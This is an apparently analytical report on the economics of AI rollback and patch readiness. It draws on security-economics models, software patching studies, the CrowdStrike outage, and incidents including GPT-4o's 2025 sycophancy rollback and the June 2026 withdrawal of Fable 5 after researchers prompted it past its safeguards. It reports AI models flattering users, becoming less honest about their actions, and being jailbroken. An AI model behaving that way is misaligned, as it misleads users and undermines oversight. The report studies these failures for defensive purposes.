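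Gordon and Loeb assume a firm already has some security staff and equipment and can add protection a dollar at a time. But much of the cost of readiness is fixed, since half a rollback system may be worth nothing. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the ceiling on justified spending by the amount of that cost. If the $20 million a year for building the tools is fixed, the ceiling rises from 37% of the expected loss to about 62%, or $49 million. The 37% rule is therefore a poor guide for a developer starting from nothing, though it is more useful to one deciding whether to enlarge an existing team.

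They also left open whether the ceiling holds for every plausible function. Under a slightly looser condition it fails, and the best amount to spend can approach the whole expected loss. They also assume that the probability of an attack is fixed, whatever the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much to invest, and the defender's best spending is then generally substantially higher. This version is probably closer to the developer's situation, because people who write jailbreaks respond to new safeguards.

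Another of Gordon and Loeb's results is less well known but may be more useful here. In their second family of functions, very vulnerable systems are so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on them and protect moderately vulnerable ones instead. With one set of values, only information with a vulnerability between about 10% and 70% is worth paying to protect. Likewise, if nearly every serious attacker gets past a safeguard, a developer may do better to give up on patching it and pay for a way to restrict the feature it protects.

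### When reacting does nearly as well

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) offers the best formal support for waiting because its defender, unlike Gordon and Loeb's firm, does not know which threat it faces. The defender owns an asset with 25 possible weak points and can buy a defence for each. It knows what the defences cost but has only a rough idea of how hard each attack is. The attacker knows exactly how hard each attack is, picks the easiest one that remains open and strikes only if it is profitable. After each round, the defender sees what happened and can buy more defences.

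Böhme and Moore compare this defender with one that has to buy everything at the start. The asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs $25,000.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if the defender can buy only once | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
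| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, the defender that can wait buys less protection at the start and suffers more attacks than one that cannot. Its return on security spending is still higher, at 52.8% instead of 31.2%, because it rarely pays for a defence that it turns out not to need. A successful attack can therefore be a sign of sensible budgeting. Something similar happened when British banks introduced chip cards with PINs. Fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the card much faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began giving customers card readers for online payments.

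With high uncertainty, a defender that has to buy everything in advance buys nothing. Early defence is then worthwhile only if the defender can also respond later, and a developer has to build much of that ability before release. Böhme and Moore assume that their defender already has it and that a new defence is always ready by the next round, so in the formula T1 is short and p is 1. When they add sunk costs, money that a defender cannot recover once spent, moderate uncertainty justifies more protection at the start. They count only the defender's own losses, and they say that public policy may have to correct for the harm to others.

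Spending before release can reduce uncertainty about where a system is weak. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to secure engineering before a product ships. This engineering helps the defender find weak points and makes attacks more expensive. Testing an AI model before launch has the same effects, and it helps the developer choose which fixes to prepare.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves a stronger result in favour of reacting. The paper models a system as a network in which an attacker moves step by step, for instance from a web server to the database behind it. The defender spreads a fixed budget over the steps, and money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the network and no defences. After each attack, it moves some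 of its budget to the steps the attacker used. The proactive defender knows the whole system in advance but must choose one fixed allocation.

Over many attacks, the reactive defender does almost as well. If B is the budget, E the number of possible steps and T the number of attacks, and all steps are equally hard to defend, the attacker's average extra profit is at most

B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + 1) / T

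The guarantee gets stronger as the number of attacks grows. With 100 possible steps and 1,000 attacks, the attacker gains at most about 5% of B per attack. After 12 attacks, which is three years of incidents for the invented developer, that limit is about 90% of B. Spending the whole budget could raise the cost of an attack by at most B, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at that point. However, Barth and colleagues do not distinguish attacks that succeed from those that fail. A popular hosted model probably attracts thousands of jailbreak attempts, and a developer that logs the blocked ones can learn from them before any do harm.

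The reactive defender can even do better than the proactive one. If the attacker wants only one of many targets, a proactive defender that doesn't know which one has to spread its money evenly and wastes most of it, while the reactive defender soon learns where to spend. Similarly, a software company that discovers five equally severe flaws might do best to put more effort into the one attackers are using.

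The proof by Barth and colleagues requires that no single attack be catastrophic and that the defender be able to move its budget without penalty. A developer can reassign engineers from one filter to another fairly easily, but it cannot recover the computing power it spent training a model. Barth and colleagues also advise companies to buy monitoring tools and build a testing lab so that they can release patches quickly. Much of that is what O'Brien and colleagues call preparation, so even this proof is an argument only against paying early for specific defences.

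### The value of keeping a way back

Being able to roll back or withdraw a model is valuable partly because the developer will know more later than it does at launch. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how to count this value for land. A government can develop a valley now, which it can't undo, or leave it alone and decide again later. According to the OECD, the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

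An invented AI case has the same structure. A developer can publish a model's weights now, or host the model for a year and then decide. From the second year on, public weights will be worth either $100 million to society, with a probability of 70%, or minus $150 million, with a probability of 30%. The average is $25 million, and the developer gets that average if it publishes now. If it waits and learns which case is true, it publishes only in the good one, so its expected value is $70 million. The difference of $45 million is the option value. In general, if A is the uncertain later value and E stands for the average,

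option value = E[max(A, 0)] − max(E[A], 0)

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information. He also proves that it is the same quantity as the value of postponing an investment, as defined in business economics. Waiting can still be wrong when option value is positive. In the example, the developer should publish at once if doing so brings more than $45 million of extra benefit in the first year.

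The developer of a hosted model can release it now and reconsider later, as long as it can still withdraw the model. Spending money on fallback models and customer contracts keeps withdrawal possible, up to a point. Without them, customers may come to depend on the model so heavily that the developer can't withdraw it in practice.

The argument changes if the developer can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agree that this strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast. But Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common than they look, because research can often answer the question without any development. Botanists can study a forest's medicinal plants while the forest is still standing. Where going ahead is the only way to learn, a small start may be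 enough, such as a few exploratory wells.

In arguing for iterative deployment, OpenAI treats AI as more like the oil field. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model: if regulators learn about harms only from real-world use, society should generally adopt AI faster so that problems show up sooner, and the case for this is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. Releasing early to learn and being ready to withdraw therefore support each other, so a developer that cites early deployment as a reason to spend less on rollback undermines its own argument. However, Fisher and Hanemann's example of exploratory wells suggests that a developer might learn much of what it needs by releasing a model to a limited number of users.

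### When there is no second chance

Most of these models don't apply to catastrophic harm. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude it because they assume a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about averages, and they consider that unrealistic for an immense loss. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender loses 2.5% of the asset's value in an attack and carries on. Barth and colleagues say that reactive defence is ill-suited to catastrophes because the defender has no "next round" in which to use what it learned.

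Arrow and Fisher's argument holds up better because it is about irreversible harm. But it still requires the developer to learn of the danger before the damage is done. If the developer can discover that a model can help someone start a pandemic only after someone has used it to start one, waiting for evidence from use has no value. The developer would have to learn from tests, near misses or weaker models.

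Harm per day is the wrong measure here as well. What counts is whether the fix arrives before the harm becomes irreversible. If H is the size of the catastrophe, r its yearly probability, and q0 and q1 the chances of stopping it in time without and with preparation, preparing pays when

r × H × (q1 − q0) > C

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. Preparation that raises the chance of stopping it from 10% to 50% is worth $40 million a year, more than the $30 million it costs. If the chance rises only to 20%, the preparation is worth $10 million. Halving the probability of the catastrophe instead would save $45 million and wouldn't depend on a fix arriving in time. So a developer can justify paying for speed against catastrophes only if it has a good chance of noticing the danger while it can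 still be stopped.

The private incentive is weaker still, because a company can't lose more than it has. If this developer is worth $20 billion, it could pay for only a fifth of the damage, even if a court held it liable for everything. The preparation worth $40 million a year to society is then worth $8 million a year to the developer.

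## What decades of software patching show

Whether preparing for quick fixes is worth the cost depends on figures that AI developers have rarely published, most importantly the chance that a quick fix works. Software companies have sold flawed products and repaired them afterwards for decades, and researchers have measured how long the repairs take, how often they fail and how many customers install them. Some of these findings apply almost unchanged to AI models, but others depend on features of ordinary programs that models lack.

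### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that can either release a program early and invest in repairs later, or wait and release one with fewer bugs. Copying a patch costs almost nothing, so the company pays once for a repair however many customers need it, whereas a carmaker that recalls a faulty model has to pay for every car. A patch that cost $2 million to write would cost $200 per customer if the product had 10,000 customers, and 20 cents if it had 10 million.

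The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* proves that this gives a software vendor a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market has grown. When costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods would, but spends more on support afterwards.

Even so, the software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, presumably because it collects only part of what customers would gain from having the product sooner. When Arora and colleagues add a competitor to their model, the firm whose product is worth more to customers always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but customers can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patching.

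This is probably the best support that software economics offers for releasing AI models early. The point about fixed costs also holds for hosted models, because a developer that retrains a model or rewrites its instructions does the work once for all users. But some safeguards, such as a classifier that has to read each request, cost money every time somebody uses the model, so their total cost grows with the market. If a model can also hurt people who never bought it, their losses are a reason to release later, and the monopolist's delay may no longer be too long.

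*Patching the Cloud* extends this line of work to vendors that run their software on their own machines, as the developer of a hosted model does. In the paper's model, such a vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the program themselves. This is true even though it bears a larger share of the cost of defects. It also makes a larger profit.

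That complicates the hope that developers will prepare more once they bear more of the harm. In the earlier invented example, bearing a larger share of the harm did make preparation more attractive to the developer, but the release date was fixed. A real developer can change both its preparation and its release date. Still, *Patching the Cloud* doesn't imply that hosted vendors repair too little, since a vendor may leave fewer defects in place than is socially efficient.

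### Are late fixes really so expensive?

Many software engineers would object to all this because of cost. They learned that an error becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a product, a claim usually illustrated with a chart Barry Boehm published in 1981. If the same were true of AI models, developers should spend most of their money on finding faults before release.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that issues become harder to resolve when they are delayed. Nearly every citation they found led back to Boehm's book or related work, which drew on projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. One later table listed nine entries as studies of what errors cost, but only one used data from real projects, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

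They then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small, with a typical team of six or seven people working for about two months. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the stages at which each error entered the product and was removed. Dividing the time spent on removal by the number of errors gave the following medians.

| Where the error entered | Time to fix at the earliest stage | Time to fix at the latest stage |
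|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (testing of single units) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Coding | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

Only the increase for planning errors was statistically distinguishable from the variation between projects. Older charts had shown costs rising 40-fold or 100-fold before a product reached its customers.

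The study's data stop before delivery, which is an important gap. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have said that on large projects a fix after delivery costs 137 and 117 times as much as an early one, respectively. Nobody can check those figures, because the companies did not provide the underlying data, but Menzies and colleagues cannot refute them either. All the projects in the study used one management method, developed by the employer of two of the researchers, and there were too few of any one type to see whether large or critical systems behave differently.

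The result is therefore evidence against a general rule, but it doesn't prove that fixes after release take little work. It also covers only engineers' time, not harm to users, which can occur before engineers make even a 16-minute repair.

Menzies and colleagues suggest that better programming languages and code management tools may have made late changes much easier than they were in the age of punch cards. If so, developers have some control over how hard late fixes are, because they can buy those tools in advance. This is an argument for readiness, although the study did not test it.

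The cost of fixing an AI model late depends on what has to change. Rewriting the model's instructions takes little work at any time. If the problem is in the training data, the developer may have to choose between an expensive new training run and a repair that leaves the cause in place. The old rule may well hold for training data even if it doesn't hold for most code.

### Fast patches and good patches

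The people who run computers have long had reason to distrust new patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, worked out how long an administrator should wait before installing one. Install too early, and the patch may break the system. Install too late, and an attacker may get in first. Their rule is to install at the earliest time t when

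p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach

On the left is the cost of installing: the chance that the patch is faulty times the expense of recovering from a faulty patch, plus the work of installing it. On the right is the chance of a break-in times the expense of cleaning up afterwards. The chance of a faulty patch falls with time because other people install it and report problems. The chance of a break-in rises as attackers share their tools. If installation is free and a break-in costs C times as much to recover from as a bad patch, the rule becomes

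p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)

To estimate how often patches fail, Beattie and colleagues went through 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Of the 19 replacement patches, three were faulty too. Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce that a patch was bad, and in one case 500 days. Most had a replacement ready on the day of the announcement, so users' main problem was finding out that the original patch was bad.

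If a patch has an 18% chance of failing and a break-in costs five times as much as a bad patch, an administrator should install the patch immediately when the risk of a break-in is above 3.6%. Administrators whose systems are at less risk can wait. Beattie and colleagues suggest waiting either 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of new problems seemed to slow at those points. Their sample included only 20 faulty patches, so the timing of those slowdowns could easily be due to chance.

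Beattie and colleagues also admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since somebody has to install first. The developer of a hosted model has to go first, because no other company will try its new safeguard for a month and report back. It can start by giving a change to a small share of traffic, but everyone else then keeps the old fault for longer. Beattie and colleagues' rule still applies, but the developer is choosing how quickly to widen the release instead of when to install.

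Later data on open-source software are somewhat more encouraging. Across 682 projects, about 7% of security fixes left the vulnerability at least partly open, and about 5% introduced new errors. Both figures are probably too low, because they include only failures whose later repair was explicitly linked to the original fix. A typical incomplete fix stayed incomplete for half a year, while developers usually corrected fixes that introduced errors in about a month.

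The difference is likely because users complain when a feature stops working, while an attacker who finds the hole still open keeps quiet. AI developers should expect the same imbalance, since people will complain when a filter blocks their harmless questions, but those who get past it have no reason to report it. A developer that judges its patches by complaints will therefore tend to loosen safeguards that are too strict and overlook those that don't work.

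If AI fixes were as reliable as these open-source ones, the chance of success in the earlier formula would be close to 0.9. The hypothetical developer would then avoid about $65 million of harm a year, compared with $50.4 million at a success rate of 0.7. But the software figures come from cases where programmers could read the code and find the error, so they are weak evidence of how often a retrained model or a new filter works.

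How software fixes fail may be more useful to AI developers than how often they fail. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) finds three common causes of incomplete fixes in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A developer mistakes a superficial feature of the crash for its cause, forgets to check similar parts of the program, or makes a new mistake while fixing the old one. All three are possible with AI. A filter might block the exact wording of a jailbreak and miss the trick behind it, or work in English and fail in Thai. An algorithm can search the Linux code for places that resemble the one a developer has just fixed, but a language model has no comparable list of places to check. The study used this kind of search on Linux to find another incomplete fix that nobody had noticed.

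AI has also made patches much faster to write, but not much more trustworthy. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by the password manager company 1Password, tested AI-written patches for recently disclosed flaws. Only 26% removed the flaw without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the program. The models were given a mixture of correct and incorrect information, as an engineer might receive in the first hours after a flaw becomes public. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, the test covered more than 6,000 patches for six serious flaws, and the models often treated symptoms instead of root causes. More detailed prompts helped, but some patches still introduced new security risks.

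At a 26% success rate, reviewers have to go through about four patches to find a good one. Testing fixes becomes the bottleneck instead of writing them, so AI developers who use their own models to write repairs will probably need more staff or tools for testing. Results varied widely between programs, and the 26% may soon be out of date because models improve quickly, but developers will still have to work out which patches are good.

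### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a security update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and reverted it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reported, and airlines, banks and health services were still struggling days later.

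The reversal protected only machines that had not yet received the file. Staff had to repair crashed machines by hand, and the number online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July. Time to remediate runs until a working fix is in use, so CrowdStrike's was closer to ten days than to 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature the company added in February, whose definition listed 21 inputs while the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early update files and the 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. One of the new entries on 19 July required a specific value there. The program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the entry because it was also built for 21 inputs.

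CrowdStrike had a more careful release procedure that might have caught the fault, but did not use it for this type of update. New versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing new methods of attack skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly. CrowdStrike has since added gradual rollout for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

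An AI developer's filters and written instructions resemble those files. Because a developer can change them quickly, without retraining the model, it may be tempted to test them less. CrowdStrike's experience suggests that these quick changes need their own tests and gradual rollout, both set up before an emergency makes them seem optional.

Recovering from a faulty change should be easier with a hosted model, because no one has to visit 8.5 million computers to undo it. However, a rollback still can't reverse what an agent has already done.

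### What makes vendors faster

In the open-source projects, developers had fixed 88% of the most severe flaws before the public learned of them, but only 59% of the least severe. They also fixed the most severe flaws sooner when flaws became public before being fixed. Still, more than a quarter of all flaws unfixed on the day of disclosure remained unfixed 30 days later.

Most software flaws have a fix by the time they become public, probably because developers found them themselves or heard about them privately first. An AI developer can also let outsiders report flaws privately, but the threat of disclosure works best when the developer is able to respond. A disclosed software flaw can usually be fixed, even if the vendor has been slow to do so. If a jailbreak exploits something the developer doesn't know how to fix, publishing it mostly helps people who want to use it.

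*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws shared by several companies' products. It found evidence that direct rivals and companies in other markets with the same flaw each affected how long a vendor took to patch. AI developers could face similar pressure when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because customers could then see who fixed it first. For software, CVE gives each flaw a common name, so outsiders can tell whether two vendors are talking about the same problem. Comparing AI developers would require something similar for jailbreaks, which are harder to count because a small change of wording can make an old one look new.

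Legislative pressure also makes software vendors patch faster. Without it, they are quicker to fix flaws that expose or corrupt data than flaws that take a service offline. Much of the harm from AI misuse falls into neither group. If someone uses a model to write a convincing scam, the model stays online and the developer's data are safe. Commercial pressure alone is therefore likely to work less well for AI misuse than it has for software.

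### Why a released patch is not an installed one

Microsoft released a patch for a critical Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, struck more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries. Attackers generally favour old flaws. In 2014, 64% of the leading attack programs used flaws from 2012 or earlier that owners could have patched.

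Beattie and colleagues partly defend owners who delay patching. They argue that an administrator who has seen patches break systems is making a reasonable choice by waiting, and that each careless patch gives others a reason to wait. Some organisations, such as hospitals, may also need to keep a device in the exact configuration that regulators approved.

But waiting to patch is dangerous. Beattie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet, and attackers could break into an old Linux system with known flaws in as little as a few days. They also cite evidence that attacks peak long after a patch appears, because so many systems still lack it. That was more than 20 years ago, and AI models that can hack on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, are likely to leave the owners of unpatched systems even less time.

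Publishing a fix can help attackers. In more than half of the open-source cases, developers added the fix to the public code more than a week before anyone announced the flaw. An attacker watching the code could work out the flaw from the fix and attack users who had no update to install yet.

A hosted model avoids most of this, since customers have nothing to install and the developer does not have to publish how the fix works. The developer has more work if it still offers several versions of the model. CrowdStrike had to adapt its repair for every Windows version of its software from 7.11 onwards, and an AI developer that fixes only its newest model may leave the same fault in the older ones.

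The installation problem is worse with open-weight models. The owner of a vulnerable Windows computer is usually the potential victim, so he has good reason to want the patch, even if he puts it off. Someone who runs an open-weight model to misuse it wants to keep the fault. Better reminders and automatic updates, which can help careless owners, won't protect the people he threatens.

### How a model's faults differ from a program's

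A typical security fix in the 682 open-source projects changed seven lines of code, and 70% of the fixes affected a single file. CrowdStrike traced its disaster to one missing input and added a check to stop the program from reading past the end of the list of inputs. It then said the scenario was "now incapable of recurring", and there is little reason to doubt that for that particular crash.

AI developers usually can't trace a jailbreak to a single faulty part, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights working together. They can train the model on examples of better answers or put a filter in front of it, but both methods rely on a sample of bad requests and have to generalise to the rest. The Linux developers who mistook a symptom for a cause could have looked harder for the cause, but an AI developer may have only symptoms to work with.

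Testing is harder for the same reason. After its outage, CrowdStrike could test every field with a specific value because a program has a finite number of fields, but nobody can list everything a user might type into a chatbot. A model may also answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a fault is fixed. Further training can also change unrelated answers. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be less honest about its actions than its predecessor, engineers could not fix the problem overnight by correcting a typing error.

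Even the meaning of "fixed" is less clear for a model than for ordinary software. A program that crashes is faulty no matter who uses it, but an explanation of how a virus enters a cell may help a student and, in rare cases, somebody planning an attack. Software patches break useful features by accident, but a developer that tightens a model's safeguards often blocks useful answers knowingly, because it cannot tell the two users apart and has to decide how many students it is willing to turn away.

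These differences apply mainly to the model itself and its safeguard classifiers. The systems around it that close accounts, limit usage, control access to tools or send requests to a fallback model are ordinary software, so engineers can fix a mistake in one of them by correcting its code. They can also test such a system in advance and expect it to behave the same way in an emergency. A developer that wants a reliable fix at short notice should therefore probably start with these systems, even though they restrict what people can do with a faulty model without repairing it.

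## How quickly hosted models have been rolled back or withdrawn

Developers of hosted models have had to undo changes or withdraw models at short notice several times since 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have published dates for some of these incidents, and one user timed a withdrawal to the minute. Most of the delay came from noticing the problem or arguing about what to do, and the technical step was rarely the slowest part.

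### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI started to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them asked it for deeply personal advice.

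According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use and feedback for two days and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt (its written instructions), which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid adding new faults.

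The whole response took about five days from the start of the rollout, including roughly three for detection and one for the rollback. OpenAI could move quickly after Sunday because it still had a working earlier version and could change the instructions for everyone without retraining anything. Changing the instructions limited the harm while the slower, more complete fix was under way.

OpenAI could have caught the fault before launch. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured it. The standard tests, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a sycophantic model also harms well-meaning ones. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

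That trial was badly suited to finding this fault. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then used the same thumbs-up ratings as part of the trial's evaluation of the new version. People often like agreement, so the preference that helped cause the fault also made the trial look successful. A larger trial with the same ratings would probably have had the same result.

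Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test scores and happy users and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". It also told users little about the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so people who noticed a difference had no announcement to connect it with.

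OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. Both measures should cost far less than a permanent response team. OpenAI still expects ordinary use to reveal some subtle faults that its tests miss, as supporters of fixing faults after release would predict. Here, it did so within three days. Whether that was fast enough depends on how many vulnerable people acted on bad advice in the meantime, and OpenAI has published no estimate of that.

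### Faults that took weeks to find

Anthropic took much longer to find three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, according to Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the system overlook the most likely next word.

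On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic shared traffic among its servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

| Bug | Start | Fix or rollback | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September, complete by 18 September | 30 to 44 days |
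| Stray characters | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Likely words overlooked | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | About 10 and 18 days |

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company runs its models on three types of hardware, and the bugs produced different symptoms on each, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to the traffic change made that day.

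Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often couldn't see the faulty answers they needed to examine. Anthropic later faced the same trade-off with Fable 5, when it decided to store customers' data for 30 days. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it identify the bugs.

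Fixing one model did not always fix the others. Claude Opus 4.1 gave poor answers from 25 to 28 August, until Anthropic rolled back the software that ran it, according to *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a page from the outage tracker IsDown. Sonnet 4 had a fault, apparently the same one, until 2 September. Anthropic might have fixed Sonnet 4 several days sooner if it had checked every model that used the new software as soon as it found the first bad one.

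Anthropic responded by building more sensitive tests, running them continuously on the live service and adding a check for unexpected characters. Some engineers thought it should have gone further. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three types of hardware was worth the slower development and the effect on customers.

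Slow detection happened again the next spring, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because users were waiting too long for answers. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find and reversed the change only on 7 April, after 34 days. Most of that delay was in deciding.
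- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce, and the fix came after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance on one measure. Anthropic reversed the change on 20 April.

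The last of these took only four days because a test finally measured the damage and a written instruction is easy to undo. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to release riskier changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version.

Users complained about all these bugs. A failed safeguard brings few complaints, so a developer could easily take longer to notice one.

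### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, outsiders reported a fault in one of Anthropic's models within days of its release, and there was a dispute over how serious it was. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners that used it to defend their systems.

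Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

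Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) covers the government's calls to Anthropic on 12 June. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) contain official notices. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. The following timeline draws on all of these sources.

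| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | The government's order reaches Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
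| 9:59 pm | The script's next request fails |

The withdrawal took 4 hours and 38 minutes from the order, and Anthropic announced it three and a half hours after the order. Anthropic has not said how it spent the time before the announcement, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other staff were in talks with the administration after learning that the order was coming. Shutting off access may have needed little more than the 69 minutes between the announcement and Willison's failed request. If so, Anthropic could probably have met the 90-minute deadline if it had agreed with the demand.

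Users of Anthropic's own apps could still carry on with a weaker model, because new sessions opened with their default model or with Claude Opus 4.8, according to the website Claude Marketplaces. Software that called Fable 5 through the API received an error message recommending Opus 4.8. A product with Fable 5's name written into its code would therefore fail unless its developer had set up a substitute.

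When a safeguard blocks a single request, Anthropic already reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. It could perhaps offer business customers the same switch when a whole model becomes unavailable, though some would rather get an error than an answer from a model they haven't tested. Letting each customer choose in advance would cost little. Opus 4.8 may have been an unreliable fallback that night, since IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on it four minutes after Willison lost access. Displaced Fable users may have overloaded it, but the log doesn't include a cause, and Opus 4.8 had already had errors earlier that week.

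#### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

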